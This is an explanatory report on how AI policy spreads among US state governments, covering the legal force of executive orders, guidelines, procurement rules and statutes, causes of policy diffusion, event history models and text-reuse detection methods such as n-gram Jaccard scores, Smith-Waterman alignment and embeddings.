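# How AI policy spreads among US state governments through copying and templates

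## The four forms of state AI policy and what counts as a substantive requirement

Congress has passed no general law on artificial intelligence (AI), and US state governments write their own policy. Since 2023, legislators in nearly every state have introduced AI bills, while governors and state agencies have acted without waiting for legislation. State AI policy takes four forms: executive orders, guidelines for public employees and schools, procurement rules for what agencies buy, and statutes. Much of the wording comes from another state's text, a federal document or a template, which is a text written for others to reuse. A copied sentence may impose a real duty, or it may be boilerplate, standard wording that obliges nobody to do anything an outsider could check. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what each form can legally do.

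### The four forms and their legal force

| Form | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Speed | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The governor | State executive agencies | On signature, without a vote | Usually no court remedy; the governor can discipline or dismiss |
| Guideline | A technology office, education department or other agency | Public employees; for schools it is often only advice | No vote, easy to revise | Usually nothing beyond workplace discipline |
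| Procurement rule | A purchasing or technology office, sometimes on the legislature's instruction | Agencies as buyers, and vendors through their contracts | From the next purchase or contract | A refused purchase or a lost contract |
| Statute | The legislature, subject to the governor's veto | Anyone the text names, private companies included | A legislative session or longer, often with a delayed start | Whatever penalty the text sets, usually with the attorney general as enforcer |

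Executive orders are the quickest of the four forms because they skip both lawmaking and agency rulemaking, but their legal force is the easiest to overestimate. LexisNexis (2021) describes them as having the force of law when the governor has legal authority to issue them. *Scope of Governor's Power to Issue Executive Orders*, a memo by the Colorado legislature's own lawyers at the Office of Legislative Legal Services, distinguishes ceremonial proclamations, directions to the executive branch, and "gubernatorial ordinances", which reach private citizens. An ordinance has the force of law, but the governor needs a constitutional or statutory provision authorizing it. A direction to agencies can rest on the governor's position as head of the executive branch, but the governor could not get a court to enforce it. An official who disregards it risks removal, demotion or "loss of favor".

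Responding to a state senator's question, the Washington State Attorney General's *AGO 1991 No. 21* (1991) concluded that the governor could not create binding duties to protect wetlands by executive order. The order said that all state agencies "shall rigorously enforce their existing authorities", which the attorney general read as only a statement of the governor's policy. By contrast, a Washington statute lets the governor impose a curfew by executive order in a declared emergency, and anyone who wilfully breaks it commits a gross misdemeanor. Some states, including Massachusetts and New Hampshire, recognize limited inherent power in the governor's office, but the attorney general found the case law nearly unanimous that an executive order cannot override a statute.

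Executive orders on AI mostly fall on the weaker side of this line. By April 2025, governors in at least fourteen states had issued one, according to the National Governors Association's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence*. The orders typically set up task forces and ask for inventories of AI tools, staff training, guidance or a report to the governor. These measures all direct the governor's own branch, and they also tend to avoid legislative review. Sharpe's *Limits on Executive Authority in Other States* (2023) lists Alaska, Maryland and Vermont as states where legislators have a fixed period to disapprove orders that reorganize the executive branch. An order that only convenes a task force would probably not trigger those powers.

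Guidelines overlap with executive orders, since an order often directs an agency to write them. Hooshidary, Canada and Clark (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures, counted at least 30 states with guidance on agencies' use of AI. Some of these documents contain firm rules despite the name. Colorado's policy, for example, prohibits the free version of ChatGPT on any state-issued device. Governors often have no command over schools. The National Governors Association's *Powers and Authority* counts 14 states where voters elect the head of the education department and 20 where a board or agency head appoints that person without the governor's approval. State guidance for schools, the subject of *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), therefore has a different chain of authority from an order to agencies, and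 usually a softer tone.

States enforce procurement rules through their control over spending. In Ohio, an agency that wants new generative AI software (software that produces text, images or code) needs approval from a council of several agencies, and its request must include a risk assessment, a privacy assessment and a security review. The agency can't buy the software without approval, so no court has to get involved. The rule applies to vendors through their contracts and doesn't affect companies that never sell to the state. Standard contract clauses for AI were still uncommon in 2024. In a survey of state technology directors that Hooshidary and colleagues cite, 9% had developed preferred contract language for AI and another 62% were working on some.

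Only a statute can routinely put duties on private companies. Colorado's SB 24-205, for example, imposes a duty of care on companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that materially affect access to things like jobs, housing or loans. Many AI statutes, however, regulate the state itself. Connecticut's 2023 law requires an annual inventory of the government's own AI systems and an impact assessment before they are deployed. Statutes are also the slowest form and the most vulnerable. A governor can veto the bill, a later legislature can amend the law, and federal law can displace it (preemption). *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026) reports that legislators have come back with narrower bills after governors vetoed or derailed broader ones. California has still enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other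 state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

### Diffusion, and things that look like it

Karch (2024), in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, gives the usual scholarly definition of policy diffusion, in which the existence of a policy in one state affects the likelihood that another state will adopt it. States influence each other through competition, learning and imitation. Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, uses nearly the same definition and stresses that widespread adoption alone does not show that a policy diffused, because diffusion requires that governments' decisions depend on one another. He notes that researchers with loose expectations easily mistake independent decisions for diffusion.

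This is a serious problem for AI policy because every state faced the same new technology at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks any public employee with a browser could use it for work. By the end of the following summer, Kansas and Washington had both issued policies on generative AI. Two technology offices looking at the same software could write similar rules, such as keeping confidential data out of it and checking its output, without either having read the other's. Calling the resemblance diffusion requires some reason to think that the later state would have acted differently, or been less likely to act at all, if the earlier one had done nothing.

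Shared wording is better evidence than shared timing, since two offices rarely write the same long sentence by accident. But both may have taken the sentence from a third document. New Hampshire based its guidelines on a European Union text about AI ethics, and another state that did the same would resemble New Hampshire even if it had never looked at New Hampshire's guidelines. Organized campaigns are harder to classify. Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, would reserve the word diffusion for *uncoordinated* interdependence, and sending one model bill (a template for a statute) to legislators across the country involves a good deal of coordination. Karch counts the groups that do this among the actors who make diffusion happen. His broader usage fits state AI policy better, as long as one tracks whether a text came from another state or from a shared source.

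One common source is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It released its *AI Risk Management Framework*, or AI RMF, on January 26, 2023 for voluntary use by any organization that builds or uses AI. The framework has four functions. Under *govern*, an organization sets up the policies, roles and training it needs to handle AI risk. Under *map*, it works out what a particular system is for, whom the system might affect and whether to go ahead at all. *Measure* covers testing, before deployment and regularly afterwards. *Manage* means ranking the risks, deciding what to do about each and keeping a way to switch the system off. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the four functions into 72 smaller outcomes and cautions that the actions are not a checklist. One outcome reads, in part, "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". This wording doesn't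 specify who is responsible or set a deadline. That makes sense in a voluntary guide, but a state that copies the sentence unchanged leaves out the same details. By November 2024, guidelines in eight states, including Georgia and North Dakota, referred to NIST's standards, and Massachusetts had included the framework in its minimum requirements for agencies. NIST is now revising the framework.

States can also fill such gaps or open new ones. Later adopters often rework the policies they borrow, as Karch points out, which is why laws on charter schools or hate crimes differ so much from state to state. An adopter might keep a bill's title and definitions but drop its penalty. Counting the states that "have" a policy would miss that change, so the comparison has to be clause by clause.

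### Scoring a clause

A clause counts as an operative requirement if it specifies all four of the following: who must act, what they must do, a standard or deadline that someone can check, and a consequence for failure. This test simplifies a scheme from political science. Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* splits statements about conduct into the actors, a word such as "must" or "may", the action, the conditions under which it applies, and an "or else". A statement with all five parts is a rule. Without the "or else" it is a norm, and without the "must" or "may" as well it is a shared strategy, something people do because it suits them.

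*Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) quotes a sentence from Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's executive order urging that "responsible and ethical use" of AI "should be conducted within a governance structure that ensures transparency, tests for bias". The sentence also mentions privacy and the state's values.

The sentence has no grammatical actor, though from context it must mean state agencies. It does include an act of sorts, which is running AI use through a governance structure. It has no standard an auditor could use to show that an agency had failed, because it doesn't specify how much transparency is enough or what size of bias a test should catch. It also has no consequence, and Pennsylvania's courts would be unlikely to supply one. The Washington State Attorney General cites a 1980 Pennsylvania ruling that executive orders without legal authority behind them "cannot be enforced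 by the courts". The sentence therefore scores one point out of four, or two on a generous reading. That score applies only to this sentence, since an order can state an aspiration in one paragraph and set a deadline in the next.

A 2022 Vermont statute created a Division of Artificial Intelligence inside the state's technology agency. According to a summary by Hooshidary and colleagues, the division must file reports to the legislature by January 15 each year. This requirement specifies who must act, what they must do, and a deadline that can be checked. The summary mentions no consequence for a late report, so the clause scores three. It would score four if, for example, the statute withheld part of the division's budget until the report arrived.

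So even a good, dated, statutory clause can fall short on the element most open to argument, the "or else". *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a paper on Crawford and Ostrom's scheme, disputes how cleanly this element divides rules from norms, because outside routine behavior one can always assume some "or else". A Vermont official who skipped the January report, for example, would presumably face questions about it at the next budget hearing. The Colorado lawyers' "loss of favor" is a similar implied consequence. If such consequences counted, nearly every clause addressed to a public employee would pass, and the test would not distinguish between them. It is more useful to count a consequence only when the text states it or another law attaches it. That means reading beyond the clause, because drafters commonly put the duties in one section of a bill and the penalties in another.

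### What the test misses

Definitions score zero because they name no actor and set no deadline, but they can decide how much a law covers. Washington's 2023 inventory covered 8,379 software applications and identified 129 of them as automated decision systems, a count that depends largely on how the term is defined. Texas tells its agencies to leave out AI embedded in common commercial products, such as spam filters and spell checkers, so a state that copied the Texas wording would get a shorter list.

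Soft wording can also create institutions and expectations. A clause that sets up a council "to study and advise" imposes almost no checkable requirements, but it creates a group of people whose job is AI policy, who meet regularly and have a reason to read what other states have done. Once enough agencies mention the AI RMF, a vendor may decide it is simplest to follow the framework everywhere, even though no clause requires it.

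The test can also err in the other direction, because a requirement with a named official, a firm date and a fine can still ask for a useless document. The test measures whether a text obliges someone to act. It doesn't measure whether the obligation makes any AI system safer, or what states do in practice. Vermont's statute also required an inventory of automated decision systems, and the state has published one for 2023 and one for 2024, regardless of any penalty for not doing so.

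### Timeline, 2023 to late 2026

The entries up to early 2025 mostly follow Kohler and NIST.

- January 2023: NIST releases the AI RMF.
- September 2023: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signs an executive order on generative AI in state government.
- October 2023: President Biden signs a federal executive order on safe and trustworthy AI.
- March 2024: Utah enacts SB 149, one of the first state consumer protection laws aimed at AI.
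- May 2024: Colorado enacts SB 24-205 on high-risk AI systems.
- July 2024: NIST adds a profile for generative AI to its framework.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for the most capable models.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a transparency law for developers of frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations).
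- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act, its own frontier AI law.
- March 2026: New York rewrites the RAISE Act.
- June 2026: Levy reports that states are increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's order.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts the AI Safety Measures Act, also on frontier AI.
- November 2026: *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* documents thousands of shared phrases in states' guidance for schools.

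## Why states copy one another

A state that adopts another state's policy may have found that the policy works, or may only want to look like the state that had it first. Political scientists usually identify four causes: learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion. Most studies test one or two of them. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested all four together, using smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. The study's definitions, and its method of telling the causes apart by their timing, also apply to state AI policy, but the sizes of its effects don't, because it measured them in cities.

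### Four causes and the traces they leave

When states learn from one another, officials look at whether a policy worked elsewhere and how much it hurt its sponsors politically, and they adopt it if the results look good. This evidence takes months or years to arrive and stays useful afterwards, so learning should produce adoptions that start late and continue for a long time. States that learn should also revise the text they copy. A state that watched a reporting duty fail elsewhere, for example, would rewrite that duty and might keep everything around it. Shipan and Volden could not measure success directly, so they measured the opportunity to learn, meaning the share of a state's population already living under a local restriction. When that share rose by ten percentage points, the odds that another city would adopt the same restriction rose by 49%. Most state AI laws are too new to have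 a record, so legislators can so far learn mainly about their politics: whether the bill passed, who fought it and whether the governor signed it.

Economic competition makes officials worry that a policy will send money across the border. A town that bans smoking in restaurants, for example, may lose diners to the next town. Shipan and Volden compared each city's population with that of nearby cities that had no restriction, so a town beside an unrestricted city five times its size scored 5. A one-standard-deviation rise in this score was associated with 33% lower odds of adopting a restriction. The pressure should last as long as the neighbors' policies do. Competition can also encourage adoption, since governments sometimes gain from having the same rules. A state afraid of losing AI companies might wait, or copy a bill but remove the duties it imposes on them. A state that wants to make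 compliance cheaper might copy another state's definitions and thresholds word for word. Because competition could explain either a missing clause or an identical one, it is hard to recognize from the text alone.

A government imitates when it copies a policy because of who adopted it rather than what the policy does. Shipan and Volden compare this to jumping off a garage roof because an older brother did. Imitators don't wait for results, so they should copy quickly or not at all, and they should copy nearly everything, including parts that make little sense in the new place. Shipan and Volden measured imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had already adopted the policy. Taken alone, this tripled a city's yearly likelihood of adopting. The estimated effect shrank by more than half when they added learning and competition to the model, so much of what had looked like imitation was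 probably learning from a larger neighbor. The timing still fitted the prediction that imitation happens quickly. When they used adoptions from two years earlier, the imitation effect fell by nearly half, while the learning and competition effects each fell by less than a quarter.

For states to copy a policy, another state has to adopt it first. In 1969 the political scientist Jack Walker scored the states on how early they took up new programs. His archived data, *Diffusion of Public Policy Innovation Among the American States* (1992), give the year in which each of the 48 continental states began each of 85 programs. Leaders in this early research tended to be larger, wealthier and more cosmopolitan. But giving each state a single score assumes that states that are early on one subject are also early on others. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) recount how critics found too much variation between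 policies to support this assumption, and how the objection largely ended the original project. The same problem arises with AI policy. California has the most AI regulations, but Utah and Colorado both passed well-known AI statutes before California passed SB 53. Adopting a policy early also doesn't mean it is the right policy, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Which States Are Most Innovative* (2012) points out.

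Coercion occurs when a higher level of government changes the consequences of adopting or rejecting a policy. Congress got states to lower speed limits and raise drinking ages by threatening their highway money. In Shipan and Volden's data, a state smoking law cut the odds of a similar city law by 26%, and a state law that expressly preempted local rules cut them by 94%. The comparable pressure on state AI policy is President Trump's order of December 2025. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) report in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, an analysis for the Brookings Institution, that the order directs the US attorney general to challenge state laws and allows the government to withhold infrastructure funds. Coercion should lead many states to act at about the same time, either by adopting federal wording or by avoiding clauses that federal officials dislike. A threat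 can also backfire if it leaves time to act. Shipan and Volden cite a North Carolina preemption law that gave localities three months to pass their own smoking rules first, and they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before.

When a big state regulates AI, other states get information, a possible competitive opening and an example to imitate, so several causes of copying can operate at once. Shipan and Volden acknowledge this overlap. They tested the timing of adoption rather than the wording of laws, so the expectations about text, which follow from their definitions, still need separate evidence.

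### The yearly chance of adoption

Most statistical work on diffusion uses event history analysis, a method that *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) brought into the study of state policy. Medical researchers use versions of it to study deaths. The researcher makes one row of data for each state in each year, and enters 1 if the state adopted the policy that year and 0 if it didn't. A state drops out after adopting, because only its first adoption counts. The states that remain are the "risk set". In the lottery data, New Hampshire, which started the first modern lottery in 1964, has a single row with a 1 in it. A state that still had no lottery in 1986, when the data end, has only zeros.

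The model estimates the hazard rate, which is the chance that a state adopts in a given year if it has not adopted already:

$$P_{it} = \Phi(a + bX_{it} + cN_{it})$$

Here $P_{it}$ is the hazard for state $i$ in year $t$, $X_{it}$ stands for the state's own traits, and $N_{it}$ is the number of bordering states that adopted before that year. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from fitting the model to the data. The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, converts the score in the brackets into a probability. If $c$ is zero, the neighbors' adoptions do not affect the hazard.

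Berry and Berry accounted for each state's own income, finances, share of religious fundamentalists (who tended to oppose gambling) and governor's election cycle. For a state with average values in an election year, their estimates give a score of about −2.22. Each neighbor with a lottery adds 0.25.

| Neighbors with a lottery | Score, election year | Chance of adopting, election year | Chance of adopting, year after an election |
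|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.22 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | −1.97 | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 2 | −1.72 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | −1.22 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| 6 | −0.72 | 23.4% | 6.5% |

Outside influence matters most when a state already has its own reasons to act. Each neighbor with a lottery adds the same amount to the score, but the resulting increase in the probability of adoption varies. In an election year, the first neighbor adds about one percentage point and the sixth adds seven. In the year after an election, when politicians have less to gain from a popular new lottery, even six neighbors raise the probability to only 6.5%.

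Small yearly chances also accumulate. If a state's yearly chance of adopting stayed at 4.2%, its chance of adopting within five years would be about 19% (1 − 0.958⁵). At 23.4% a year, it would be about 74%.

A positive $c$ does not show why neighbors matter. Berry and Berry suggest that a neighbor's lottery provides information and political cover, and that it also takes money from residents who drive across the border to buy tickets. States may therefore be learning from their neighbors or competing with them, and $c$ combines the two effects. In *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964 - 2007*, Lutter followed the same policy for two more decades and found signs of both regional competition and growing social legitimacy.

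### When every state reacts to the same event

Neighboring states often resemble each other, so they may adopt the same policy without copying each other. Two farm states with similar budgets may adopt a lottery a year apart because both ran short of money. Berry and Berry put the states' own traits and their neighbors' adoptions into the same model, so that the neighbor effect would shrink toward zero if shared traits explained everything.

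A common shock, such as the release of ChatGPT, is harder to deal with. Suppose fifty states ignore one another's policies. In year one, each has a 2% chance of writing an AI policy, and one does. Then a new technology arrives and the chance rises to 30%. About 15 of the remaining 49 states act in year two, and about 10 of the remaining 34 in year three. For simplicity, assume that no state had a neighbor with a policy at the start of the first two years and that every state had at least one by the start of the third. States without such a neighbor then acted in 16 of 99 cases (16%), and states with one acted in 10 of 34 (29%). Having a neighbor with a policy seems to nearly double the chance of acting, even though no state copied another.

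Researchers usually correct for this by comparing states within the same year, either by giving each year its own term in the model or, less thoroughly, by adding a time trend. In year three of the example, a state with four adopting neighbors is no more likely to act than a state with one, so the false effect disappears.

Adding year terms to a model can also hide real copying. If legislators in forty states all read California's bill in the same spring, or all download the same federal framework, adoptions rise together regardless of location, and the model attributes that rise to the year. This matters a lot for AI policy because the most likely sources are national documents and a few prominent states, rather than neighboring states.

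### Why short-staffed legislatures borrow text

Wanting a policy and copying its wording are separate decisions, and Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018) modeled them in that order in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*. They gathered the texts of nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014, including "stand your ground" self-defense laws and laws that let parents leave a newborn at a safe place. They used a computer to compare each adopted bill with the earlier adopters' bills and kept the highest similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

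Legislatures with longer sessions, higher pay and more money for staff, which political scientists call more professional, copied less. All else equal, the model predicts a score about 21 points lower in California, the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, the least. With a second index of professionalism, the gap is about 14 points. States that adopted a policy later copied more, perhaps because a standard version had emerged by then.

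Staff spending is the obvious explanation, since staff do research and drafting. With session length and salary held constant, each extra $100,000 of staff spending per legislator was associated with a score 3.9 points lower. But this result was no longer statistically significant when Jansa and colleagues used a method with weaker assumptions about the data. The evidence for professionalism as a whole is stronger than for any one part of it.

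Interest groups had written model bills for six of the 12 policies. A model bill raised similarity by about nine points and made adoption more likely. Professional legislatures copied less than others whether or not a policy had a model bill, so template writers aren't the only reason for the pattern.

Laws with a high similarity score can still differ in important ways. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defense law scores 88 against Florida's, but Oklahoma's also protects people who use deadly force at work. Legislators also copy errors. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake legislators had copied from a model bill of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that promotes pro-business legislation in the states.

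ALEC is the best-studied supplier of templates, and it now has a model bill on AI. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) argues that lawmakers rely on business proposals when they lack the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathize with business. He tested this using leaked internal ALEC documents. His summary for the LSE (2014) describes a dataset of the states that enacted ALEC bills in 1995 and the legislators who sponsored them. States enacted more of the bills if they spent less money on their legislatures, if their legislators spent less time on lawmaking, or if their legislators were more conservative. Resources and ideology are hard to separate completely as explanations, because voters who like small government may also like a small legislature.

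Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, digitized nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from ALEC, a business lobbying group. Templates like these can replace the example of other states altogether. Garrett and Jansa, writing for the LSE (2015), found that on two issues legislators tended to base their bills on interest-group models rather than on other states' experiments.

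Even a good policy can work less well when a state copies it. Jansa told Route Fifty, in *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022), that copying was associated with about a 12% reduction in success for organ-donor registration. He added that a state gets most of the benefit just by having the policy.

Hansen and Jansa (2021), in *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, extended the comparison to 18 policies and found that legislatures with few resources rework complex policies about as much as well-funded ones do. If an AI bill counts as complex, a small staff may be a weaker reason to expect wholesale copying than the 2018 results suggest. All of this research concerns legislatures. A state technology office with two people and a deadline for AI guidelines presumably has the same incentive to borrow, but these studies didn't test that.

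### What tests on AI policy found

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024), Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues applied the event history method to AI laws. They used a National Conference of State Legislatures list of 181 AI bills from 2018 to August 2022, of which states enacted 27. They found no statistically significant effect on adoption from a bordering state having already adopted an AI law, or from an ideologically similar state having done so. The chance of adoption rose steeply with each passing year and was lower in states with high unemployment. They suspect that legislators don't want to be seen promoting a job-destroying technology when the economy is weak. States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt, though the evidence for this is weaker.

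The data are too thin to rule out that states were copying their neighbors. With so few enactments and 15 explanatory variables, the main estimate for neighbors is compatible with anything from cutting the odds of adoption by more than half to raising them almost fifteenfold. A separate model of bill introductions, which are more common, also showed no clear neighbor effect, again with a wide margin of error. The strong time trend could reflect growing awareness of AI everywhere, or many states reading the same few documents. High inflation also appeared to discourage adoption, but that result deserves some suspicion because the inflation figure is national. It is the same for every state in a given year, so it can only distinguish one year from another.

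Legislative professionalism made no significant difference to whether a state adopted an AI law. This is compatible with the finding by Jansa and colleagues, which concerned the wording of laws that states had already decided to pass.

Ideology did not significantly predict adoption in the same models, but individual legislators increasingly voted along party lines on AI bills. Parinandi and colleagues found this pattern in more than 1,700 votes from 32 roll calls between 2019 and 2022. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support bills that protect consumers, while votes on bills aimed at economic development showed no clear partisan pattern.

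Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, explain how an issue can start out bipartisan and then change. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They also studied debates over AI regulation that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois had enacted. Both sources pointed to broad bipartisan support between 2019 and 2022. Neither party owned the issue yet, legislators deferred to academics and other nonpartisan experts, and sponsors could present AI as a question of, for example, insurance pricing instead of civil rights. The researchers call choosing a friendlier policy area in this way "subsystem shopping". Sponsors had less room to do it as lobbying became better organized and proposals moved from soft measures toward stronger regulation.

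If that account is right, legislators may also be changing where they look for bills to copy. In 2020 a Republican legislator could borrow an AI bill from Illinois without much political risk. A legislator today may look first at states run by the same party, or at a template from a friendly organization. This shift would apply mainly to bills that regulate companies, since *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* found no partisan pattern in guidance for schools.

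The newer evidence on bills does show a partisan divide. In January 2026, Denford and colleagues counted 385 AI bills, with at least one in every state. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of traits associated with an outcome and doesn't estimate each trait's separate effect. High activity was associated with either a Democratic-leaning electorate and a younger population, or high income and a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois fit both combinations. Low activity was associated with a Republican-leaning electorate, an older and poorer population, or an older population and a Republican governor.

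*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), a follow-up by the same team of Denford, Dawson and colleagues, covered 386 bills as of October 20, 2025, and found that bills failed more often in richer and better-educated states. Passage rates also varied by subject. States had passed 44 of 114 bills on "responsible governance" (38.6%), but only 15.5% of those on transparency and trust, and an even smaller share of those protecting individuals. Denford and colleagues suspect that the governance bills were mostly routine institution-building that met little ideological resistance. Many of the transparency and protection bills were still pending, so these rates may change. If they hold, the enacted AI laws that other states can copy will more often organize government than put duties on companies.

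Neither Brookings analysis includes what other states had done earlier, so neither can test for diffusion. Wealth and party control might explain why New York and California both act on AI, but not whether New York legislators read California's bill. Event history models include other states' adoptions, but not the wording of the laws. Parinandi and colleagues describe an Alabama measure on promoting AI innovation and a Colorado ban on discriminatory algorithms in insurance. In a model of first adoptions, either counts as a 1. A researcher could find out whether Alabama took its text from another state, and which one, only by comparing the documents.

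## How copied text is detected

Comparing 1,000 AI bills by hand would mean checking almost half a million pairs, so researchers use software to search for text reuse, meaning the same or nearly the same wording in two documents. They then read the pairs it finds. The software can look for shared runs of words, the best-matching passage, similar sentences or similar meaning.

### Shared word sequences

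An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. To list the n-grams in a document, software slides a window through it one word at a time. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of different n-grams they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It ranges from 0, when the documents have no n-gram in common, to 1, when they have all of them in common.

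Suppose a state adopts this invented clause: "Each agency shall publish an inventory of its AI systems by July 1 each year." A second state copies it but writes "a list" instead of "an inventory". Each version has 15 words and therefore 14 two-word sequences. The new wording changes three of them ("publish an", "an inventory" and "inventory of") and leaves 11 in common. Together the clauses contain 14 + 14 − 11 = 17 different sequences, so their Jaccard similarity is 11/17, or 0.65.

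A third state copies the original but changes "shall" to "may". This changes only the word pairs "agency shall" and "shall publish", so the similarity is 12/16, or 0.75. The third state's clause counts as the closer copy, even though it doesn't require agencies to publish anything. The same change lowers the score much less in a long bill. If a bill has 2,000 words and no repeated word pairs, the similarity is still 0.998.

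Longer sequences produce fewer chance matches but miss edited copies. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* used sequences of five, eight and ten words. At ten words, the "a list" clause shares no sequences with the original, while the "may" clause still scores 0.33. *STEREO* (2021), a study of text reuse in scientific papers, treats each matching n-gram as a "seed" and extends it into a longer passage, so a new sentence inserted into copied text doesn't hide the copying.

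### The best-matching passage

Local alignment finds the best-matching pair of passages in two texts, allowing for small edits. The usual version is the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981 to compare genetic sequences. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) applied it to state bills, giving 3 points for each pair of matching words and subtracting 2 for a mismatch and 3 for a gap, where one text has a word that the other lacks.

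The software builds a grid with the words of one bill down the side and those of the other along the top. It fills in each cell from the cells above and to the left:

$$M_{i,j} = \max\{M_{i-1,j-1} + s(a_i, b_j),\ M_{i-1,j} - 3,\ M_{i,j-1} - 3,\ 0\}$$

Here $s(a_i, b_j)$ is 3 if word $i$ of the first bill is the same as word $j$ of the second, and −2 if it isn't. A diagonal step pairs the two words, and a step down or across leaves a gap. The zero lets a new match start wherever the score would otherwise fall below zero. The highest number in the grid marks the end of the best match, and the software traces the path back from there until it reaches a zero.

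Linder and colleagues illustrate this with an Alaska bill and a North Carolina bill. With the values above, the best alignment scores 32:

| Alaska | North Carolina | Points |
|---|---|---|
| is amended by adding | is amended by adding | 12 |
| (gap) | a | −3 |
| new | new | 3 |
| sections | article | −2 |
| to read: article | to read: article | 9 |
| 6. | 80. | −2 |
| compact for a balanced budget | compact for a balanced budget | 15 |

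The name of the policy contributes 15 points, and the other 17 come from ordinary wording for amending a legal code. In practice, Linder and colleagues also subtracted more points for the first gap in a run than for the ones after it, because someone editing a bill often inserts several words at once.

### Similar sentences and similar meaning

Fuzzy sentence matching measures how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into another. The ACLU and Brown University study by Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, compared sentences of at least ten words this way. It counted a bill as "highly similar" to a model bill if at least ten of the model's sentences matched the bill at 80% or more. The invented "may" clause would match the original at about 95%. The ten-sentence cutoff excluded a Connecticut bill that The Record, a news site, had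 linked to a template reportedly written by the software company Workday.

None of these methods deals well with a sentence that someone has rewritten from scratch. For that, researchers use embeddings. A neural network turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, trained so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two lists, $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

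The top of the fraction multiplies the lists position by position and adds the results. Dividing by the lists' geometric lengths keeps large numbers alone from producing a high score. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1.

The formula also works on plain word counts. The original clause contains "each" twice and 13 other words once, so its squared length is 4 + 13 = 17. The "may" version has the same squared length and shares "each" and 12 of the other words, so the cosine is (4 + 12)/17, or 0.94.

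Two passages can be unrelated even when their embeddings have a high cosine similarity. Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, sampled pairs of congressional bill subsections whose embeddings had a cosine of at least 0.85. People labeled 4,721 of the pairs and judged 51% unrelated. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* treated text that met its strictest cutoff, 0.98, as verbatim and used a cutoff of 0.80 for close paraphrase.

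Training on labeled bills improves detection considerably. Kim and colleagues tested several models on sorting pairs of subsections into five grades, from unrelated to identical, and scored them on a scale that penalizes both missed and false matches. The best model scored 80 out of 100, compared with 38 for a classifier based on alignment, but it scored only 52 on pairs that shared less than half their text. A state that copies one duty from a long provision and writes the rest itself would probably produce such a pair.

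All the measures that can be worked out by hand for the invented clause rank the version with no duty as the closer copy:

| Comparison with the original clause | "shall" becomes "may" | "an inventory" becomes "a list" |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, two-word sequences | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Jaccard, five-word sequences | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Jaccard, ten-word sequences | 0.33 | 0 |
| Alignment score (identical text scores 45) | 40 | 35 |
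| Cosine of word counts | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Someone has to read the matched clauses, because any cutoff low enough to admit the "a list" version also admits the "may" version. Kim and colleagues kept "almost identical" separate from "identical" for a similar reason. Replacing "tax credit" with "tax exemption" changes one word but creates a different policy.

A language model could read the documents. Loffredo and Yun (2025), in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, propose giving models search and analysis tools so that they can work as research assistants. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* used Claude Sonnet 5 to check what two people had recorded about each document. The model's answers differed from the recorded ones on 145 of 1,080 entries, and on review the researchers judged the model correct on 60. Accepting all its corrections would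 therefore have introduced more errors than it removed.

Embeddings can also compare a policy with a description of what it might contain. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) did this for 91 policy documents, using a written rubric for each attribute. The result describes a policy's content but doesn't show where it came from.

### Testing alignment on 500,000 bills

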